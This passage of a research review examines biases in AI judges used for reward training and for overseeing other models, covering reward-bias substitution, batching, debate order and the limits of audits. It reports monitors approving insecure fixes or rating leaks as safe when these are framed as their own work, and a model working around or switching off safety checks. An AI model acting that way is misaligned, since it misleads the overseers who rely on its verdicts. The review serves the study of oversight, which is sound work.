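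Wu used the corrupted reward models to select answers, not to train a policy. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected answers.

With clean labels, selection raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and was practically zero when half were swapped. However, every corrupted reward model scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of four. A developer who watched only the reward would therefore have seen steady improvement even when selection had practically no benefit.

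The clean reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and no people rated the selected answers. Reinforcement learning could do more damage than selection, because the policy can learn to write answers that the original model would almost never produce.

### What optimisation does after a correction

Developers who discover that a judge favours some feature often correct the reward for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can strengthen another unwanted feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

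corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

(A token is a word or word fragment.) They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. These are the averages at the two ends of the range:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Answers became shorter, as intended. But the policy also became more confident and got fewer trivia questions right, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they were, so the penalty caused the changes.

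Lamparth and colleagues think that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. At λ = 4, a ten-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.4 points. Leaving it out avoids that penalty and makes the answer sound more confident, which tends to raise its score from reward models. Accuracy may instead have fallen simply because shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts. Either way, the correction would have looked successful in a test that measured only length.

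They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can improve one starting policy and harm another, because the two policies go on to write different answers. The remedy is to train a policy on the corrected reward, then measure its answers for quality and for several features besides the corrected one. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none for which all of these results had been reported.

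Correcting a context effect could cause a similar shift, although length itself isn't a context effect. If a judge rewards citations and the developer penalises them, the policy might turn to an authoritative tone or precise-looking numbers. The experiment found such a shift with one small policy and one reward model, which is a reason to check for it but doesn't show that it always occurs.

### Judging all criteria in one prompt

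A judge can also distort the reward when it assesses many things at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that an answer met. The judge assessed either one criterion per prompt or all of them together. (These batches contain several criteria for one answer, unlike the batches of unrelated items in earlier experiments.)

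Batching made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, marked more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list, so a criterion's position affected its verdict. The larger judge, with 20 billion parameters, changed much less.

Batching had a small effect on the trained policies. It gave the higher score in 6 of 16 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. The average loss, calculated from the published scores, was about 1.2 points out of 100 with the smaller judge and 0.4 with the larger. The largest single loss was 3.9 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on training as limited, but they also conclude that batching generally makes the judge less useful for training.

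The effect may have been small partly because the judge scored all eight answers to a question against the same list of criteria, so any leniency that applied equally to all of them cancelled out. But batching did harm the signal by giving more of the answers identical rewards.

The order of the judge's own output mattered more consistently. Policies did best, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Asking such a judge for reasons first could therefore add distortion rather than reduce it.

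### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a policy on labels distorted by an attraction, compromise or framing effect. Wu's swapped labels come closest, but they did not favour any particular kind of answer. The prediction that a decoy could make one style of writing more common therefore remains untested in training.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a similar gap for human raters. They propose that stressful working conditions might change what raters prefer, and offer a plan for testing this but no training results. As with other shared biases, collecting more labels wouldn't help if many raters changed in the same direction. Similarly, the effect of decoys may depend on whether they favour each style equally often, so an experiment should vary that balance.

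Suppose that each question has two good answers, one built around a worked example and one around a general explanation. An AI judge compares them under four conditions:

| Condition | Third answer in the prompt | Expected effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | none | baseline |
| Neutral | worse than both in every respect | none |
| Balanced decoys | a worse version of each style equally often | none on average |
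| One-sided decoys | always a worse version of the worked-example answer | favours worked examples |

The researchers would keep only the preference between the two main answers, so that the reward model never learns from the decoy, and would randomise the order of the answers. They would then train identical reward models and policies on the four sets of labels, with several random seeds and values of β.

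If one-sided decoys change a 50–50 split into the 58–40 split of the earlier illustration, the reward gap is 0.37. The theory then predicts that a policy that starts with worked examples in half of its answers would end with them in 59% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. With balanced decoys, the share should stay at 50%. The actual change would probably be smaller because real answers differ in quality as well as style.

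A pilot should first test whether the judge shows a decoy effect on written answers. The researchers would need about 460 sets of answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 59%, and about 9,800 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52%.

The same design works for the other two effects. For compromise, the length of the third answer would make either the shorter or the longer of the two main answers the middle option. For framing, the judge would choose the better answer in one condition and the worse answer in the other, and the labels from the second condition would be reversed before training. The judge might choose an answer with striking strengths and striking flaws in both conditions, and the wording of the question would then change how often the policy writes such answers.

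People should also label the same sets, and the researchers should train another policy on the human labels for each condition. If one-sided decoys shift the human-trained and AI-trained policies by similar amounts, replacing people with an AI judge barely changes the distortion. If only the AI-trained policy shifts, the distortion comes from the AI judge.

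## Studies of AI judges that oversee other models

An overseeing judge reads what another model has done and decides whether to allow it, block it or pass it to a person. In training, a judge that scores every answer half a point too low does no damage, because the equal shifts cancel out. But an overseer usually compares each score with a fixed threshold, so half a point can determine whether a harmful action goes ahead. Random errors also matter more, because a slot effect that averages out over many labels can still change a single verdict.

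### Small shifts near a threshold

The misbehavior that AI judges look for is usually rare. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around or switching off safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Suppose a judge scores the risk of each action from 0 to 10 and blocks any action that scores 6 or higher. Harmful actions score 7 on average and harmless ones 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The table shows what happens if something in the prompt shifts every score.

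| Shift in scores | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 50 | 3 | 99.95% |
| −0.5 | 31 | 23 | 99.95% |
| none | 16 | 135 | 99.85% |
| +0.5 | 7 | 620 | 99.37% |

A shift of −0.5 nearly doubles the number of harmful actions the judge misses, but accuracy improves because the judge raises fewer false alarms. A developer who tracked only accuracy would think the judge had improved.

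If the shift is known and affects all actions equally, the developer can move the threshold. That doesn't work when the shift depends on the context, as it can when some prompts include an earlier failing score.

### When the judge did the work itself

Coding tools often ask the model that wrote a piece of code to review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They kept the code or action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation:

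- As unlabelled work, it appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the same turn, the model produced it and rated it in a single reply.
- As an earlier turn, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The ten models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all are now superseded. The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-5 wrote fixes and rated their correctness. When the fixes appeared as unlabelled work, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 92% when the fixes appeared as an earlier turn and 89% when they appeared in the same turn as the rating. Ratings of failing fixes rose more than ratings of working fixes, which rose only a little.

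Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure fixes, then asked the models whether to approve the fixes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a fix when it was presented as their own work. In a simulation where a model could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 when it was unlabelled, but 0 when it was presented as Claude's own action. The opposite pattern, with a high rating for its own action and a low one for the unlabelled version, was 5 to 10 times less common.

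The gap in ratings depends on both the format and the judge having written the code. If the gap arose only because a question about unlabelled work invites a harsher rating, it would be the same whoever wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues tested this by having the models rate one another's code, placed where the judge's own reply would normally be. (Researchers call this an off-policy test, and a test on the judge's own output an on-policy one.) Most of the gap disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 told GPT-5's working and failing fixes apart 99% of the time in both self-attributed formats.

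There were exceptions. In 200 ready-made scenarios about using a computer, such as handling phishing emails, the format shifted ratings even though the judge hadn't chosen the actions. Simply telling the judge who wrote the code had little effect, typically less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning didn't consistently help, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.

Running a monitor on a fixed set of good and bad actions is a convenient way to choose a score threshold, but it can overestimate how many harmful actions the monitor will catch when it later judges its own work. In the worked example, if the model's own harmful actions score one point lower than those in the fixed set, the monitor will catch 50% of them instead of the expected 84%.

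The easiest remedy is to present each action in a new conversation as unlabelled work, though this costs more because the judge can't reuse the processing of the original conversation. A developer who keeps the judge in the original conversation to save money should test that format on actions the judge has just produced. These tasks were all short, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unknown.

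Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to remember their past choices as better than the alternatives. They didn't run the test on people, so the two effects can be compared only in direction.

### "Your own selection"

Ownership labels had a clearer effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026). To keep judges from recognising material by its style, the researchers gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients and had each model pick the best 20 for a story, 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

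Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Much of this preference was probably deserved. For example, Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. Two judges barely distinguished between the selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. Among the other eight, the preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict the judges were.

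Chae and colleagues then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared with both labels, so half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. The table shows how much the labels changed the scores of five of the judges, compared with the scores they gave without a label.

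| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, but the labels affected them differently. Labelling everything as another model's work would make GPT-5.5 a third of a point stricter and leave Claude Opus 4.7 almost unchanged, so no single correction to the threshold would suit both.

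The effect was smaller on 90 research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. The label raised scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility.

These results are fairly consistent with the weak effect of stated authorship on code. If we convert both scales to 0–10, the label made a difference of about 0.7 points for the story selections and 0.2 for the proposals, compared with less than 0.5 for code. Perhaps labels have more effect when quality is largely a matter of taste.

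### What other agents' opinions change

When several models work on a task together, each can read the others' answers before finalizing its own, and the judge overseeing them may see the whole discussion. If the judge gives lower ratings after a bad discussion, the answer may have become worse, or the judge may have reacted to the discussion itself.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates these two effects. Four small open models each answered 1,500 questions with known answers, then answered again after reading the opinions of six invented people. The six all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges then rated the same final answer twice, once without seeing the opinions and once with them.

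The opinions changed the answers considerably, and wrong opinions had more influence than right ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to support the wrong claim. The average estimate was 14.2% without opinions, 9.0% when all six opinions were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong.

The opinions also changed the ratings of identical answers, but in opposite directions for different judges. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. If it had a 50% chance of rating an answer above 3 out of 5 without the opinions, the fitted effect would change that chance to about 65% with right opinions and 35% with wrong ones. Ratings from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted the other way, and those from Qwen 2.5 7B hardly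 changed.

Because judges can shift their ratings in opposite directions, the choice of judge can distort a study's conclusions. Suppose wrong opinions make an agent's answer worse, and its rating falls from 4.0 to 3.4 when the judge can't see those opinions. If the judge can see them, one like Mistral might give 3.1 and one like Gemma 3.7. The study would then report a fall of 0.9 or 0.3 points, when the true effect on the answer was 0.6.

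Most judges may have moved the way they did because an answer looks better beside worse ones, which would be a contrast effect like those in people. Or they may have been more likely to accept wrong answers when six people agreed with them. Guerra and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't record whether the answer matched the opinions.

The judges weren't very good at the task to begin with. The four open models rated answers known to be right only 1.59 points above answers known to be wrong, compared with 3.30 points when they could see the correct answer. A judge that knew the correct answer might also pay less attention to the opinions, but the experiment didn't test this.

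An overseer can't always ignore the discussion, since the problem may be in what the agents said to each other. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first rate the answer without seeing the discussion, then report whether reading the discussion changes the rating.

### Does debate among judges correct a shared bias?

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges that argue with one another notice each other's mistakes. A judge scored two answers, and a critic commented on its verdict. The judge could revise its scores in each of three rounds.

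The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the two answers. These are the results for swaps on MT-Bench. The unbiased critic is a model with altered attention, whose own verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers.

| Judge | Critic | No debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | same model | 82% | 72% | 72% |
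| GPT-4o mini | same model | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | same model | 81% | 77% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | unbiased | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | unbiased | 81% | 80% | 82% |

With an ordinary critic, the verdicts became less consistent in the first round and did not recover. The same happened when the researchers lengthened one answer, told the models that most people preferred one answer, or asked them to reason first.

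Ma and colleagues show that debate makes verdicts less stable, but their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that it amplifies bias. Their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so the judge may have changed its verdict more often for reasons unrelated to bias. Repeating each debate with an identical prompt would show how many verdicts change anyway. The unbiased critic mostly prevented the loss of consistency. It made GPT-4o mini slightly more consistent, but on a second dataset it left Llama 3.3 70B less consistent (79%) than it had been alone (82%).

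Another design worked better. Several judges gave separate verdicts, and a meta-judge model read them all and reached its own. With four verdicts to read, GPT-4o mini's consistency under swaps on the second dataset rose from 79% to 85%.

This design worked less well when every model had been told that most people preferred one answer. With all four verdicts, GPT-4o mini became 1 to 3 percentage points more consistent than it was alone, while Llama 3.3 70B became about 5 points less consistent. That makes sense if position effects partly cancel out across judges but an influence on all of them remains, like the correlated errors in a panel.

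### Order effects between two debaters

In a different kind of debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models with more knowledge than their judge. The judge has to hear one side first, and the second speaker may have the advantage of replying to the first speaker's last argument.

AI judges show order effects when they oversee other models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that judges often favoured one position, and more strongly in debates than in other formats, such as one where a single model argues for one answer. Running each debate in both orders did not change this preference on average. This is expected, because using both orders gives each answer a turn in the favoured position but does not change the judge's preference for that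 position.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), speaking order affected GPT-4o's verdicts on claims about Covid and the climate more than it affected those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models' accuracy in ranking arguments depended on where in a debate the arguments appeared. Giving the models worked examples with reasoning reduced the difference in accuracy.

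People seem to have a similar problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker's suspect about 60% of the time in both cases.

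However, the experiment used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two where it spoke first may have been easier to solve, so the 22-point difference is weak evidence of an order effect. Running every story in both orders, with people and AI judges reading the same debates, would give a proper comparison.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote one side's arguments, for instance to add jargon or make them longer. The rewrites moved people's choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result shows that some rewrites influence both people and models, but not which are more easily swayed.

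In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo was consistently overconfident in its verdicts, while people who judged the same debates were underconfident. A developer who accepts only verdicts above 90% confidence should therefore expect more errors from such a judge than its confidence implies.

### What published audits disclose

AI companies now use AI judges to assess their own models before release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, by an outside writer, summarizes the method described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An investigator model puts the tested model into difficult simulated situations, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behavior on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions for each tested model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

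*Section 4b* of the same summary reports the test closest to the research on context effects. Anthropic checked whether its models scored a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. The bias was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. In the worked example, even a 0.2-point shift would raise the number of missed harmful actions from 16 to 21.

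This test varies what the judge is told about authorship, which also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. It can't measure how lenient a model is when it reviews its own previous reply. A separate judge that reads the transcript in a new conversation isn't doing that, so the test is more relevant to audits that use such a judge than to tools that review their own code.

The test also provides no information about order, batching or wording. Each raises a specific question about an audit with 30 dimensions:

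- **Order:** would the scores change if the judge considered the dimensions in a different order?
- **Batching:** does the judge score all the dimensions in one reply, where an early score could influence later ones? Sharing a prompt made one small judge more lenient when it checked lists of criteria.
- **Wording:** would an equivalent description of a dimension, or a different scale, change which sessions count as bad?

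The September card has sections on possible blind spots in the audit, self-recognition bias and signs that the model was aware of its grader during training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Claude Mythos 5. If the same judge scored every model with the same prompt, a context effect that shifted all the scores equally would not change this ranking. An effect that shifted one model's scores more than another's could still change the slight difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

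Rare behaviour is a harder problem than the ranking. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000. An audit of 2,300 independent sessions would contain 2.3 cases on average. If the judge misses 16% of these cases, the audit has a 14% chance of flagging none. If a context effect raises the miss rate to 50%, that chance rises to 32%. A company could check for such an effect by rescoring the same transcripts, including some known to be bad, with the dimensions reordered, separated and reworded, and publishing how many verdicts change.
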